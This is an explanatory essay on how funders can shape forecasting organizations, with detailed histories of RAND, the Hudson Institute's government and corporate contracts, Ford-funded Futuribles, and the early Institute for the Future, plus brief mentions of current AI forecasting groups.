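# Who Pays for Forecasts: Funding and Independence from Postwar Futures Institutes to AI Forecasters

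## Forecasting organizations and how money can influence them

A forecasting organization mainly produces statements about the future, or measurements of trends meant to support them. These organizations took roughly their present form in the decades after the Second World War. Most have been private institutes, one was an office of the US Congress, and several of the newest are small nonprofits that study artificial intelligence (AI). Few earn much from ordinary readers, so a government department, company, foundation or wealthy donor usually pays for the work.

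Forecasting organizations produce different kinds of work. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, became known for scenarios, and the AI Futures Project writes them today. The Institute for the Future in California and, much later, the Forecasting Research Institute have relied on surveys of experts. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of world population, industry and resources. On the website Metaculus, members of the public assign probabilities to future events. Epoch AI mostly tracks trends in the computing power and other inputs behind AI, while METR mostly tracks trends in what AI systems can do. Futuribles, a French project, published essays on possible political futures, and the US Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on the likely consequences of new technologies.

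*Disciplinary trends in the use of the Delphi method* defines the Delphi method as a process in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the whole panel's answers, and then answer again, revising if they wish. This repeats until the answers settle or the panel has completed a number of rounds fixed in advance.

A scenario is a plausible story about a hypothetical sequence of events, told in some detail. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who made the technique famous, wanted scenarios to show how a situation might come about step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent, divert or help it (quoted in Fosbrook 2017, *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*).

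The organizations and studies in the table began between 1961 and 2024. The five youngest make up the current generation as of late 2026.

| Start | Organization or study |
|---|---|
| 1961 | Hudson Institute |
| 1962 | Futuribles (application for its main grant) |
| 1968 | Institute for the Future |
| 1972 | *The Limits to Growth* |
| 1972 | US Office of Technology Assessment (closed in 1995) |
| 2015 | Metaculus |
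| 2022 | Epoch AI |
| 2022 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2022 | METR (a separate organization since 2023) |
| 2024 | AI Futures Project |

### RAND and the postwar institutes

Delphi and the scenario both originated at RAND, a research organization in Santa Monica, California. The US Army Air Forces created RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company just after World War II to keep civilian scientists working on military problems, according to RAND's *Our History*. It became an independent nonprofit in 1948. The Air Force still supplied most of its money up to 1962, according to Hounshell's *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (1997).

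Some of RAND's forecasts were good. In June 1957 it warned the Air Force that the Soviet Union would orbit its first satellite around September 17, and Sputnik went up on October 4, according to Time's *Top Hand at Rand*. A 1964 Delphi study by Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon covered a wider range of subjects, including nuclear war, mining on the moon and the chemical control of aging. Andersson (2012) writes in *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* that the study drew attention across the Western world. RAND's people then brought its methods to other organizations. Kahn took scenarios to the Hudson Institute, and Helmer co-founded the Institute for the Future, which Andersson describes as a "civilian RAND".

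The Air Force gave RAND unusually generous terms. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, RAND could start its own studies and turn down Air Force proposals that did not suit its staff. Yet Time reported in the mid-1960s that 95 percent of its effort went into purely military research. The right to refuse work evidently did little to broaden the agenda, though this does not necessarily mean that anyone at RAND felt constrained. Hounshell notes that many of its researchers thought their mission was to save the human race. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* reports that the trustees did not decide to branch out into social welfare research until July 1966.

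Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher, and Robert Jungk, a German-language journalist, complained in 1969 that governments, militaries and large corporations had commissioned and paid for at least four fifths of all work on the future. They feared that the powerful would monopolize knowledge of what was coming. The figure is an estimate by two opponents of the arrangement, but RAND's accounts help explain their concern.

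### Kinds of money

The terms of funding matter as much as its source. In contract research, a client orders, defines and pays for the work, and often has rights over the results. The recipient of a restricted grant may spend it only on a named project. A general support grant funds an organization as a whole and lets it choose its own projects. These labels are only a rough guide to how much freedom an organization has. RAND's early arrangement, for example, was formally a contract but in practice came close to general support.

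How a funder can influence a forecasting organization depends on the kind of funding. A client who specifies the question and method and will own the report can intervene at almost any stage. A donor who gives general support leaves most of those decisions to the organization, but still makes the important decision of whether to give again.

*How governments influence public health research* (Senior, Teimouri and colleagues, 2025) catalogues ways that funders influence research. The review found 17 documents that reported government influence on studies, and identified 126 separate forms of it, from the first design of a project to the release of its results. Some were blunt, such as a change of staff or a delayed report, while in others a researcher gradually learned which proposals officials liked. The review covers only documents in which somebody reported influence, so it cannot be used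 to estimate how often influence happens.

### Five points at which money can act

Money can influence a forecasting organization at five points: which questions it studies, which staff and methods it chooses, what it concludes, whether it publishes, and whether it survives. To illustrate these, suppose a small institute forecasts when driverless trucks will replace truck drivers, and gets most of its income from a truck manufacturer.

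Agenda influence is the effect of money on which questions forecasters ask, as distinct from its effect on their answers. Suppose a manufacturer pays an institute to forecast when driverless trucks will become cheaper to run than ordinary ones, and nobody pays for a forecast of what will happen to towns that live off truck stops. Even if the institute answers honestly, the public will hear a lot about costs and nothing about the towns. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) gives a real case from nutrition, in which Coca-Cola's sponsorship moved research on obesity toward physical activity and away from diet.

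It is hard to prove that a donor has changed the agenda of a forecasting field, because proof requires some idea of what people would have studied without the money. Historians of Cold War physics have disagreed over the same problem. Paul Forman argued in 1985 that military funding changed the content of American research in quantum electronics. In reviews of a later book that extended Forman's thesis, Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger replied that nobody had shown that research departed from some natural path, and that the money had generously supplemented work already under way. Hounshell, who describes the dispute, treats it as unresolved.

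Next the institute chooses whom to ask and how. The manufacturer offers a list of automotive engineers for a Delphi panel, and the institute, short of time, uses it without adding insurers or highway police. If engineers expect the technology sooner than those groups do, the panel will forecast an earlier date than a mixed panel would, even though nobody has told it what to answer. Brown (1968), a member of RAND's own staff, named both the choice of experts and the questioning technique as problems with the method in *Delphi Process*.

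Most people who distrust a sponsor worry that it will press forecasters to change their findings. In the invented case, the panel's median date is 2045. After a call from the manufacturer, the institute rewrites its summary to open with the most optimistic quarter of the panel, who expect the change by 2036. The 2045 figure is still in the report, on page 31. A colleague or a journalist can at least detect this kind of interference by comparing the draft with the final version.

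A funder's influence is harder to detect when a report is never published. For example, a manufacturer of self-driving vehicles might fund a study that concludes that snow and ice will keep human drivers on northern roads until the 2060s. If its contract gives it ownership of the results, it can withhold them. Each forecast the public sees may still be sound, but the published forecasts as a group will lean toward early dates. Editorial independence, the right to publish findings without approval from a funder or subject, protects against this. An organization that takes no money from a company may still need the company's permission to publish tests of its products. Four of the 17 documents that Senior and colleagues reviewed described governments that had blocked publications.

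Finally, suppose the institute has kept its editorial independence and publishes the snow study anyway. The manufacturer lets its contract lapse, and the institute closes within a year. A competitor that expects driverless trucks by 2035 hires two of the institute's analysts. The average opinion among working forecasters has changed, even though no one altered a forecast. The prospect of closure can also influence an institute's work well before any closure, if staff who know where next year's salaries come from begin to prefer safer projects.

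The strength of this last lever depends on how much the funder and the institute need each other. In 1962, when Congress was pressing the Air Force to spend less on outside consultants, Air Force secretary Eugene Zuckert tried to rein in RAND. RAND's president, Franklin Collbohm, replied that he would rather close RAND. Hounshell relates that Zuckert's deputy then went back to the old terms and complained that he had done so "with a gun at our head". RAND won even though it depended almost entirely on the Air Force for money, because the Air Force had come to depend on its work. An institute could not use this threat if its funder could easily manage without its forecasts.

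### Selection and influence

Money can lead to findings that favor a funder through influence or selection. Influence, in the strict sense, means that the funder changes what forecasters think, through pressure, gratitude or fear of losing the next grant. Selection means that the funder finds forecasters who already hold views it favors and helps them do more work.

The clearest account of selection comes from medicine. In the 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to judge drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown at Harvard wanted to measure whether patients lived, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the faster measure. Those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and their measure became the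 standard one. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs sharply raised the risk of death. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, stress that Morganroth held the same views before and after he began working with industry, so the companies had no need to corrupt him.

Holman and Bruner built a simulation to rule out hidden pressure. Twenty simulated researchers repeatedly choose between two treatments, one with a true success rate of 50 percent and the other 45 percent. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, to update their beliefs based on their own results and their neighbors'. Each measures success differently, so the rates they observe scatter around the true ones. A company that sells the worse treatment funds any researcher whose method shows that treatment succeeding more than 48 percent of the time, and the money pays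 for extra trials.

In each round, there is a 2 percent chance that one researcher leaves and is replaced by a newcomer. The newcomer adopts the method of researcher *k* with probability Eₖ / ΣEₙ, where Eₖ is the number of trials that *k* runs and ΣEₙ is the total for the community. Researchers who run more trials therefore pass their methods on to more newcomers. As the company paid for more trials, the community settled on the better treatment less often, even though the simulated researchers could not respond to money. The company had this effect only when researchers' methods differed at the start.

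It is hard for an outside observer to tell whether a funder selected forecasters who already held a favorable view or influenced the views of those it funded. If ten forecasters expect driverless trucks soon and ten expect them late, a funder could pick six who say "soon". It could also pick three from each group, and the three who said "late" could then change their minds. In both cases, someone who arrives afterwards would find six funded forecasters who all say "soon" and an unfunded group with mixed views. A statistical link between a sponsor and favorable findings, known as sponsorship bias, could therefore result from either selection or influence.

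Comparing what forecasters said before and after they were funded can miss the influence of money, because funders may drop people whose views change. The cardiologist Robert Winkle began as an industry-funded enthusiast for certain heart drugs. When he found signs of deadly side effects and started to test more rigorously, the companies canceled his contracts. Anyone who later examined only the researchers still funded by industry would have found people whose views had never changed, because Winkle was no longer among them.

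Editorial independence protects a forecaster whom a funder wants to silence, but it does nothing about selection, where the funder supports a forecaster who already says what it likes to hear. Money from a neutral source doesn't automatically help either. Holman and Bruner found that an independent funder who simply rewards the most productive researchers makes the bias worse, because industry money is part of what made them productive. Forecasting may be more vulnerable to this problem than medicine. The heart drugs were eventually tested in a decisive trial, but a forecast about 2060 can't be tested for decades, and until then forecasters have to be judged by their reputation and output rather than their accuracy.

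### Actual and perceived independence

Auditors have long distinguished between being independent and appearing independent. The US Government Accountability Office's government auditing standards require both. "Independence of mind" means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's professional judgment. "Independence in appearance" means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's independence. A forecaster can have either without the other. An institute with only one sponsor may resist its every request and still appear to be under its control. Another with thirty small donors may look independent even though its director hopes for a job with one of them.

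Readers can inspect only the circumstances in which a forecast was made, not their effect on the forecaster's judgment. For that reason, the usual definition of a conflict of interest, which Bero and Grundy take from the US Institute of Medicine, refers to circumstances that create a risk to judgment. The conflict exists whether or not anyone's judgment has suffered.

The appearance of a conflict of interest can itself have practical consequences. RAND left Douglas Aircraft in 1948 partly because Douglas was bidding to sell planes to the Air Force while housing the Air Force's own advisers. Hounshell writes that Douglas's managers feared this apparent conflict would hurt their bids. The separation dealt with that problem, but RAND relied on the Air Force as much as before.

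Disclosure is the common response to such doubts. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, asks researchers to state the funder's role in designing, conducting, analyzing and reporting a study, and its authority over these activities. A forecasting organization could publish the same kind of statement with each report. Readers would also need to know how much of the organization's budget for the next year depends on that funder, which a statement about a single study would not include.

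## Contracts from governments and companies: the Hudson Institute

Herman Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute that July with Max Singer, a RAND colleague, and Oscar Ruebhausen, a New York lawyer. They set it up on the site of a former mental institution in Croton-on-Hudson, north of New York City. Unlike RAND, which had begun with a single customer that could afford to be generous, Hudson relied mainly on contract research for its income for most of Kahn's lifetime, selling studies to whoever would pay.

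Kahn was the institute's chief asset. His book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which argued that a country could survive a nuclear war, made him famous and alarmed many readers. Hudson soon employed at least 80 people, according to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving's evaluation of Kahn's later technology forecasts, but a New York Times journalist still described it in 1968 as a "one-man think tank".

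The best figures for Hudson's early income come from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). It added up the contracts Hudson had won from its founding through fiscal year 1966.

| Sponsor | Value of contracts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Civil Defense | $1.72 million | 30% |
| Other government agencies | $3.43 million | 60% |
| Non-government organizations | $0.59 million | 10% |
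| Total | $5.74 million | 100% |

Government agencies therefore supplied 90 percent of Hudson's funding. They included the Air Force, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. Fosbrook records that the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's office for speculative research, hired Hudson in 1962 to study the changing international security environment and renewed the contract every year until 1972.

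### Civil defense and the 1968 audit

The Office of Civil Defense, part of the Department of the Army, planned fallout shelters and other protection for civilians in a nuclear war. It signed its first contract with Hudson, for $503,286, in November 1961, four months after the institute opened. It signed seven more by January 1966. Under each of them, the government covered Hudson's costs and added a fixed fee. The office made several of the awards because it wanted Kahn's expertise.

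Hudson had little bargaining power with the civil defense office. The eight contracts made up 30 percent of everything Hudson had sold, but Hudson received only about 3 percent of the office's research money over the same years. In 1962 RAND's president had got what he wanted from the Air Force by threatening to close RAND. The same threat from Hudson would not have worked, because the office had about 120 research contractors.

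In 1965 the House Armed Services Committee took an interest in the Pentagon's heavy use of "think factories", as people then called such institutes. The General Accounting Office responded by examining three of Hudson's eight civil defense contracts, together worth about $600,000. Its auditors reviewed both parties' records, visited Hudson's offices in Croton and interviewed staff. The office published the results on March 25, 1968.

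Hudson had delivered 11 study reports under the three contracts, and civil defense officials thought seven were either less useful than expected or in need of major revision. Fosbrook reports this as seven of eleven contracts, which makes Hudson's record look much worse than it was. A year of a Hudson researcher's time cost the government between $45,000 and $52,000. The auditors could not determine what the seven reports had cost because Hudson kept its accounts by contract, not by study.

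Some of the officials' comments were scathing. One division director returned a draft on low-budget civil defense as "a rehash of old, if not tired, ideas" and complained of sensationalism. His successor refused to publish a study of blast shelters because it added nothing to what was already known, and he thought its author knew too little about the subject. A third report was meant to show that managing a crisis program requires preparation in peacetime. The official in charge wrote that "such a goal has long been achieved," but he approved the report because the government had already paid for it and a colleague had liked it.

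The client's power over publication is clearest in the case of a study on cheap fallout shelters. Hudson submitted a draft in March 1965, and the office sent it back for rewriting. In July the office cleared a new version for unlimited distribution. In December a new division director reread it and decided that many of its assumptions were either obvious or unproved. By May 1966 the office had demoted the study to a working paper that nobody outside its research directorate could see and nobody could quote. Hudson revised it three more times before the office cleared it again in March 1967, two years after the first draft. Every recorded objection concerns the quality of the work or its usefulness. However, one of the director's complaints was that Hudson's recommendations showed ignorance of what the office was already doing, and an official with a program to defend may not be impartial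 about that.

The auditors themselves mostly criticized the client. The contracts described the work so broadly that almost anything would fit. One task was to evaluate emerging world situations, predict how they might develop over the next decade, and work out what this implied for the choice of civil defense programs. The office's rules required three formal conferences during each contract, but the auditors found no record of any. Hudson sent its first progress report on one contract after seven months, when two thirds of the planned work was done. An official then asked what several of the studies had to do with the contract. His superiors criticized Hudson, but decided that the studies could just about fit the description and accepted them.

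The civil defense office partly defended Hudson. It noted that the auditors had examined three of eight contracts and faulted seven of about 25 reports, and it argued that it wanted an institute like Hudson to stimulate thought. Officials also told the auditors that they had not watched these contracts closely because Hudson's earlier work had been very good.

Kahn replied in a courteous letter in October 1967. He agreed with many of the suggestions for ordinary research, but said that Hudson's work was more speculative and needed unusual freedom. Hudson, he said, took only contracts that allowed this. He wrote that one should judge such work by its batting average, and be suspicious if the average got too high, because the researchers were probably not being adventurous enough. He added that officials often react badly to research that comments on their own programs.

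This defense has some merit, because an institute that pleases its client every time is probably telling the client what it already thinks. But Kahn's letter doesn't say what batting average would be too low, and the average is only useful if someone outside the institute judges the studies. The auditors reported what officials thought of the studies and made no judgment of their own, so readers can't tell from the audit whether the seven reports were poor or merely unwelcome.

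It did lead to closer supervision. The office started to require detailed work plans and fuller progress reports, and it made its staff follow the rule on conferences. The auditors hoped the government could specify what it wanted to learn without telling researchers how to find out. That would protect Hudson's methods and conclusions but give the client more control over the questions.

### *The Year 2000*

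Hudson was already looking for other customers. Hudson Institute's *History & Values* explains that the institute turned to domestic, social and economic issues as funding for military research decreased. The decrease is only part of the explanation, because Hudson opened its Futures Program for companies in May 1964, when the Pentagon was still buying research steadily. Kahn also wanted to study broader subjects. According to Fosbrook, Hudson's 1965 annual report shows the institute looking for a way to move from defense into larger economic and social questions.

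He found an opportunity in Boston, where the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society, had set up a Commission on the Year 2000 in 1964 under the sociologist Daniel Bell. Bell thought the country had no adequate means of anticipating its problems and that it dealt with them piecemeal. The commission's members, mostly academics, discussed subjects from biomedical science to privacy and the computer. The commission was funded by the Carnegie Corporation, a large foundation, and the Corning Glass Works Foundation, according to the academy's online exhibit *Commission on the Year 2000*.

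Kahn joined the commission in 1965. Its working papers, published in Daedalus as *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), included "The Next Thirty-Three Years", an essay by Kahn and his Hudson colleague Anthony Wiener. The papers made news abroad. That August, the New Zealand Press Association's *Year 2000*, a dispatch from New York, reported that Americans could expect computers and robots at home, a gross national product of $4 trillion and almost no privacy.

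The commission then paid Hudson to develop its scenarios further, and Kahn and Wiener turned the result into a book, *The Year 2000* (1967), which became a bestseller, though nobody had planned for that. The book centered on what they called the Standard World, a projection of 13 long-running trends, such as the spread of secular attitudes and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, that assumed nothing very surprising would happen. In this world, incomes rise almost everywhere and technology overcomes scarcity. Kahn and Wiener expected that by 2000 most misery would come from the "anxieties and ambiguities of wealth and luxury" rather than from physical want.

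The book also makes more specific forecasts. It lists a hundred technical innovations that the authors thought very likely by the end of the century, including weather control, artificial moons to light large areas at night, and programmed dreams. The Kirkus review, *Toward the Year 2000*, picked out the predictions that East Germany would still exist, that the cost of transmitting data would plummet, and that Japan, Brazil, Mexico and India would become great powers. The reviewer found all this "often surprising but hardly breathtaking".

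Kahn and Wiener also set out variations in which the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disorderly, including one in which NATO collapsed. They wrote that a third of a century without any major surprises would itself be very surprising, but most readers remembered the Standard World.

Foundations paid for *The Year 2000* through the commission. But Coefficient Giving describes the book as five years of Hudson's work on the future cobbled together, and government agencies had bought most of what Hudson produced in those years. Fosbrook found that the book's passages on method repeat, almost word for word, a report that Hudson wrote for ARPA in 1963. Taxpayers had therefore financed part of the book before any foundation did. Corning Glass International was also among the first companies to join Hudson's Futures Program, though nothing suggests that it influenced the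 book's contents.

The grant brought Hudson more than research money. The institute, known for its work on nuclear war, now had a learned academy's name on its forecasts and a bestselling book, and companies wanted to hear more.

### Selling one study to a hundred companies

Hudson had gained some practice through its Futures Program of 1964. For a fee of $5,000 to $25,000, a company got reports, newsletters and places at seminars. According to Fosbrook's list from Hudson's archive, the first year's clients included IBM, the aircraft maker Lockheed and Sprague Electronic.

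In December 1969 Hudson launched a more ambitious study, "The Future of the Corporation and the Corporate Environment", which became the Corporate Environment Program the following year. It was a multi-client study, in which many companies pay for the same research and all receive the results. About 100 companies eventually paid, including General Electric, Mitsubishi, Shell, Volvo and Xerox. Fosbrook writes that executives paid heavily to hear Kahn but gives no price for the program. At the earlier program's prices, 100 companies would have paid between $500,000 and $2.5 million in total. Hudson's sales to non-government clients in its first five years had come to $587,000.

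Hudson began with a general description of the world its clients would do business in from 1975 to 1985. The staff drafted projections, circulated them as research memoranda and collected them in a multi-volume study, which they revised as events made it out of date. Sponsors also received essays and books of charts, and could attend meetings in the United States, Europe and Japan.

Much of the value came from hearing Kahn speak. Companies sent executives to a conference center for days at a time, where he talked through hundreds of slides, using two projectors at once. The discussion continued over long meals and walks. Hudson warned that some of his charts might be unintelligible or misleading to anyone who had not heard the talk. Shell's planners first learned about scenarios at these seminars and later developed their own well-known version.

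Hudson seems to have chosen most of the topics, at least for the shared study, which is an advantage of having many clients. If each of a hundred sponsors pays about the same, an unhappy one can take away only 1 percent of the program's income, and no sponsor can dictate a question or own the answer. Single companies could also buy a briefing. In 1971 the construction company Bechtel arranged three hours with Kahn for its managing directors. He covered changing values, technological crises that might slow growth, the rise of Japanese business, and how multinational companies organize themselves.

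Sponsors of the program received memoranda such as *Hudson Standard World #1* (Kahn and Martel, 1974), which forecast that world population and economic output would both follow an S-shaped curve. Growth would speed up for about another decade, then slow over the next century or two until both leveled off. Kahn and Martel put gross world product in 2000 at $15–20 trillion in 1974 dollars and expected population to settle at between 10 and 30 billion. In answer to *The Limits to Growth*, they argued that growth would slow because people became rich, urban and secure and had fewer children, not because the world ran out of food or resources.

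Much of this general material did not stay private for long. A copy of the memorandum ended up in the files of Richard Cheney, who worked in President Ford's White House. Kahn also reused slides, jokes and whole arguments from one audience to the next, and his secretaries turned transcripts of his talks into drafts of his books. But Fosbrook could not study what companies did with the scenarios, because the companies restrict access to their archives.

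Two years after the memorandum, Kahn and his Hudson colleagues William Brown and Leon Martel presented the argument to the public in *The Next 200 Years* (1976). They expected a world of about 15 billion people in 2176, with an average output per person of about $20,000 in mid-1970s dollars, and allowed wide margins of error on both figures. So corporate sponsors had paid for at least an early version of the book's case for growth.

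### Did clients buy optimism?

The social philosopher William Irwin Thompson saw a clear connection between Kahn's forecasts and his customers. He argued that Kahn's projections favored the growth of corporations and machines over people and the environment, and taught future leaders to treat growth as the only measure of progress. A forecaster invites suspicion when he tells a hundred multinationals that the world will get steadily richer and that they will help to make it so.

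The dates count against the simplest version of the charge, that money from corporate clients such as Mitsubishi made Kahn an optimist. Kahn was already arguing in 1960, before Hudson existed, that people could survive and recover from a nuclear war. The Standard World appeared on his seminar charts in 1966, when companies and other private clients had supplied only a tenth of Hudson's contracts.

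Kahn was also willing to annoy the people who paid him. *On Thermonuclear War* caused such a furor that he and RAND parted ways. In the audit, civil defense officials complained about Hudson's tone and unsolicited advice. Kahn and Martel warned corporate sponsors to expect inflation, monetary disorder and crises in every kind of institution. They compared the coming decade to the prosperous one before 1914, which they pointed out had included a major depression and ended in a world war. They also saw little to restrain Pakistan or Iran from building nuclear weapons.

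But clients may have selected Kahn for his views, as drug companies selected Joel Morganroth. The civil defense office's work rested on the assumption that preparation could save lives in a nuclear war, and the office made a special effort to hire the country's best-known believer in that assumption. Companies probably chose Kahn in a similar way. He told the National Association of Manufacturers in 1968 that society would soon ask industry to behave in a less profit-oriented way, which was unwelcome news to manufacturers, but he also saw many benefits in letting private business run a good deal of the country. The association had him back the next year, and a staff memo reported that no other part of the meeting had drawn so many favorable comments.

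Sponsors' influence is harder to rule out after 1970. Fosbrook, who is generally sympathetic to Kahn, notes that the scenarios in the corporate program projected more straight-line growth than those of *The Year 2000* and were less dark. Customers may have shaped the product, but the change would also fit a combative man who spent those years arguing with *The Limits to Growth*. Fosbrook's observation rests on a reading of the texts rather than a systematic comparison, and the 1974 memorandum still describes plenty of trouble. The scenarios seem likely to have drifted slightly toward what sponsors liked, though the evidence is thin.

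One passage in the memorandum shows how hard such cases are to judge. Kahn and Martel argue that cutting the number of cars could reduce pollution by a factor of two or three at best, while a redesigned engine might reduce it by a factor of 10 to 100. This argument suited General Motors, one of the companies that paid for Kahn's briefings, but it was also a good argument. Catalytic converters and other controls have since reduced the main pollutants in car exhaust far more than any government has reduced the number of cars.

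The funding's clearest effect was on what Hudson studied. For the civil defense contracts, it studied which programs the country should choose under various conditions. Judging by their listed subjects, none of the eight contracts covered whether the country should spend the money on something else. The corporate program studied the world as an environment for corporations, so it treated changing values, for instance, as something for managers to anticipate. No trade union commissioned a similar study of what the same decade would be like for its members.

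Hudson also studied poorer countries, but often for outside clients. The institute studied economic development in Angola, then a Portuguese colony, and Fosbrook describes a "flying think tank" that the Portuguese government commissioned to bolster colonialism. An independence movement might have asked different questions about Angola's future, but it could not have hired Hudson.

Fosbrook defends the method by pointing to the alternative worlds that always accompanied the Standard World and that critics such as Thompson tended to ignore. These alternatives show that Kahn took uncertainty seriously. They are a weaker defense against the charge of agenda influence, because they usually described different conditions under which the same clients would have to operate.

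### After Kahn

Hudson was short of money well before Kahn died. During the 1970s more think tanks competed for government work, and the institute came to rely on grants from companies such as IBM and Mobil. Kahn died suddenly in July 1983, at 61. Clients had come to Hudson largely for him, which made their contracts hard to keep after his death.

The City of Indianapolis and the Lilly Endowment, a foundation built on the Eli Lilly drug fortune, recruited the institute to Indiana in 1984. It continued forecasting at first. *Workforce 2000*, a 1987 study for the US Department of Labor, described the changes American employers would face by the end of the century, and the Hudson Institute still counts it among its landmarks. But Hudson increasingly worked on policy, including the design of Wisconsin's welfare-to-work program in the 1990s. SourceWatch's *Hudson Institute*, an entry in a wiki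 about lobbying and think tanks, describes the institute as more openly conservative after Kahn's death. In 2004 the institute moved to Washington to concentrate on foreign policy and national security.

Donations from individuals, foundations and companies now pay for most of Hudson's work. In 2021 it took in $37.4 million, spent $19.4 million and had an endowment of $81.1 million, a reserve that its founder, Herman Kahn, never had. Hudson has still taken money from companies that stood to gain from its conclusions. In 2016 the New York Times reported that a Hudson analysis in favor of more nuclear-powered aircraft carriers had gone to a House subcommittee without mention that Huntington Ingalls, the company that builds them, had paid for part of it. Hudson called the omission a mistake.

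## Founding grants that ran out: Futuribles and the Institute for the Future

Hudson had to find paying clients within months of opening. Two other futures organizations of the 1960s started with money from the Ford Foundation, then the richest private foundation in the United States. Futuribles, in Paris, lost its grant in 1967 and turned to the French state for funding. The Institute for the Future, which still exists, opened in Connecticut in 1968. It soon depended on contracts, and then on subscriptions as well.

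### A Ford project in Paris

The Ford Foundation spent heavily on European social science in the 1950s, and its officers worried that French scholars were too drawn to Marxism and too little interested in method. They thought an independent research center could bypass both the universities and the state planners. Ford found a director, Bertrand de Jouvenel, through the Congress for Cultural Freedom, an international organization of anti-communist intellectuals. Jouvenel was a conservative political theorist who had moved in fascist circles before the war and had trouble regaining a place in Parisian intellectual life after it.

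In *The Future of the World*, Andersson (2018) reconstructs the project from Ford's archives and de Jouvenel's notebooks. The idea came from Waldemar Nielsen, Ford's officer for the social sciences, whom de Jouvenel met at a seminar run by the Congress. Nielsen suggested a "looking forward" project on how democratic institutions would develop, and de Jouvenel called it "the Nielsen project" in his private notes. De Jouvenel was already working with Ford money in 1960, and in 1962 he applied for a grant to publish essays on the subject by leading thinkers. Andersson describes the grant's purpose and supervision in detail, but not its size.

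De Jouvenel now turned his newsletter of economic statistics for businesses and planners into a series of essays called *Futuribles*, a contraction of the French for "possible futures". The essays covered planning methods in India, workers' councils in Yugoslavia, development planning in Ghana and the future of the peasant in Eastern Europe. Ford hoped to encourage a liberal alternative to Marxist planning in several of these countries. It also sent de Jouvenel to Poona, in India, to open a second office.

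Surviving letters document Ford's influence on the agenda, which is usually hard to prove. Ford's officers proposed the subject and considered several candidates before settling on de Jouvenel. Shepard Stone, the foundation's director of international affairs, then directly supervised the planning of the essays with Michael Josselson, who ran the Congress. Daniel Bell, who later chaired the Commission on the Year 2000, went to Paris in 1962 to evaluate the project for Ford and afterwards joined its board.

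De Jouvenel was still hard to steer. He dropped a planned study of the conditions for democracy in Africa and Asia and turned to the theory of forecasting. In *The Art of Conjecture* he argued that the present contains the seeds of many possible futures, which people have to imagine before they can judge which are likely or desirable. Bell told Stone in August 1962 that this interest was philosophical and lacked practical application. Andersson found complaints at Ford that de Jouvenel had strayed from the agreed purpose, and his lack of organization also exasperated the officers. They still kept paying for another five years.

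De Jouvenel also thought about who should pay for forecasts. In a paper he gave at RAND in 1964, he proposed a "surmising forum" where experts would exchange conjectures about politics and society. The forum could be a public agency with constitutionally guaranteed independence or a free market of independent institutes. He preferred the market, although Futuribles itself depended on a single buyer. Andersson calls the proposal a sales pitch for Futuribles.

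Ford did not renew de Jouvenel's grant when it expired in 1967. By then President de Gaulle had taken France out of NATO's military command, and American interest in the country had faded. Ford was still willing to fund futures work, but it had also become interested in newer forecasting projects, including the proposed Institute for the Future. Any organization with one large donor risks losing much of its funding if that donor stops giving. Forecasting groups faced this risk again in 2026, when a philanthropic fund for forecasting closed.

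### The CIA disclosure

The press revealed in 1967 that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had secretly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom. Josselson had been the main link between the two. According to Andersson, the Ford Foundation had channeled CIA money to the Congress and had intended Futuribles to become the Congress's venture in social science.

This is a close connection, but it does not show that the CIA paid for Futuribles. The problem of Josselson's own role is better documented. He worked with the CIA, helped to plan essays that appeared as independent scholarship, and oversaw the English translation of *The Art of Conjecture*. Readers could not have learned of his involvement from the bylines.

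The disclosure's effect on Futuribles' reputation is harder to judge. Some observers had mocked the project well before 1967. Robert Jungk, the journalist who later complained about who paid for futures research, attended its 1965 conference in Paris and wrote about it in the Sunday Times. He quoted a delegate who compared governing to selling soap, since both require thinking about tomorrow's consumers, and added that Futuribles was very good at that. The Congress continued to pursue futures research after the scandal. It reorganized under a new name, and Bell organized one of its first seminars afterwards, on futurology.

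Futuribles lost its Ford grant in the year of the disclosure, but the scandal may not have been the cause. Ford's complaints about de Jouvenel go back to 1962, and the foundation had enough other reasons to stop.

De Jouvenel turned to the French state planning office, which in 1965 had begun to take an active interest in long-term studies. This was awkward because he had presented conjecture as a defense against planners, whose programs he thought could commit a society to a future before the rest of the community could object.

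### The Institute for the Future's public aims

In May 1966, Olaf Helmer, RAND's leading forecaster, and several colleagues drew up a prospectus for an Institute for the Future. They wanted to explore the possible futures of the United States and the international community, work out which were desirable and why, and look for ways to make those more likely. The institute's articles of incorporation, which it still quotes, describe a society that needs tools to deal with social and economic questions before they become critical problems.

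The institute opened in Middletown, Connecticut, in 1968. Helmer's co-founders included Theodore Gordon, his partner in the 1964 Delphi study, and Paul Baran, an engineer who had worked on communication networks at RAND. Frank Davidson became the first president. SourceWatch's *Institute for the Future* names four early supporters besides Ford: RAND, the Russell Sage Foundation, the Eugene and Agnes Meyer Foundation, and the Conference Board, a business research group. It does not specify which gave money and which offered encouragement.

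Stanford Libraries' *Institute for the Future* (2018), a guide to the institute's archive, and the institute's own *What We Do* both mention Ford's founding grant but do not give its size or terms. It could have been general support or restricted to particular projects. The institute did not rely on the grant alone for long. Its first numbered report, a four-volume study of employee benefits for the chemical company DuPont, is dated April 1969.

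The project closest to the prospectus was a "future state of the union" report. Helmer modeled it on the president's annual address to Congress, but it would describe where the country was heading. The Russell Sage Foundation paid for the work. Helmer delivered reports on the idea in October 1970 and May 1972, and the institute's report list contains no later reports on it.

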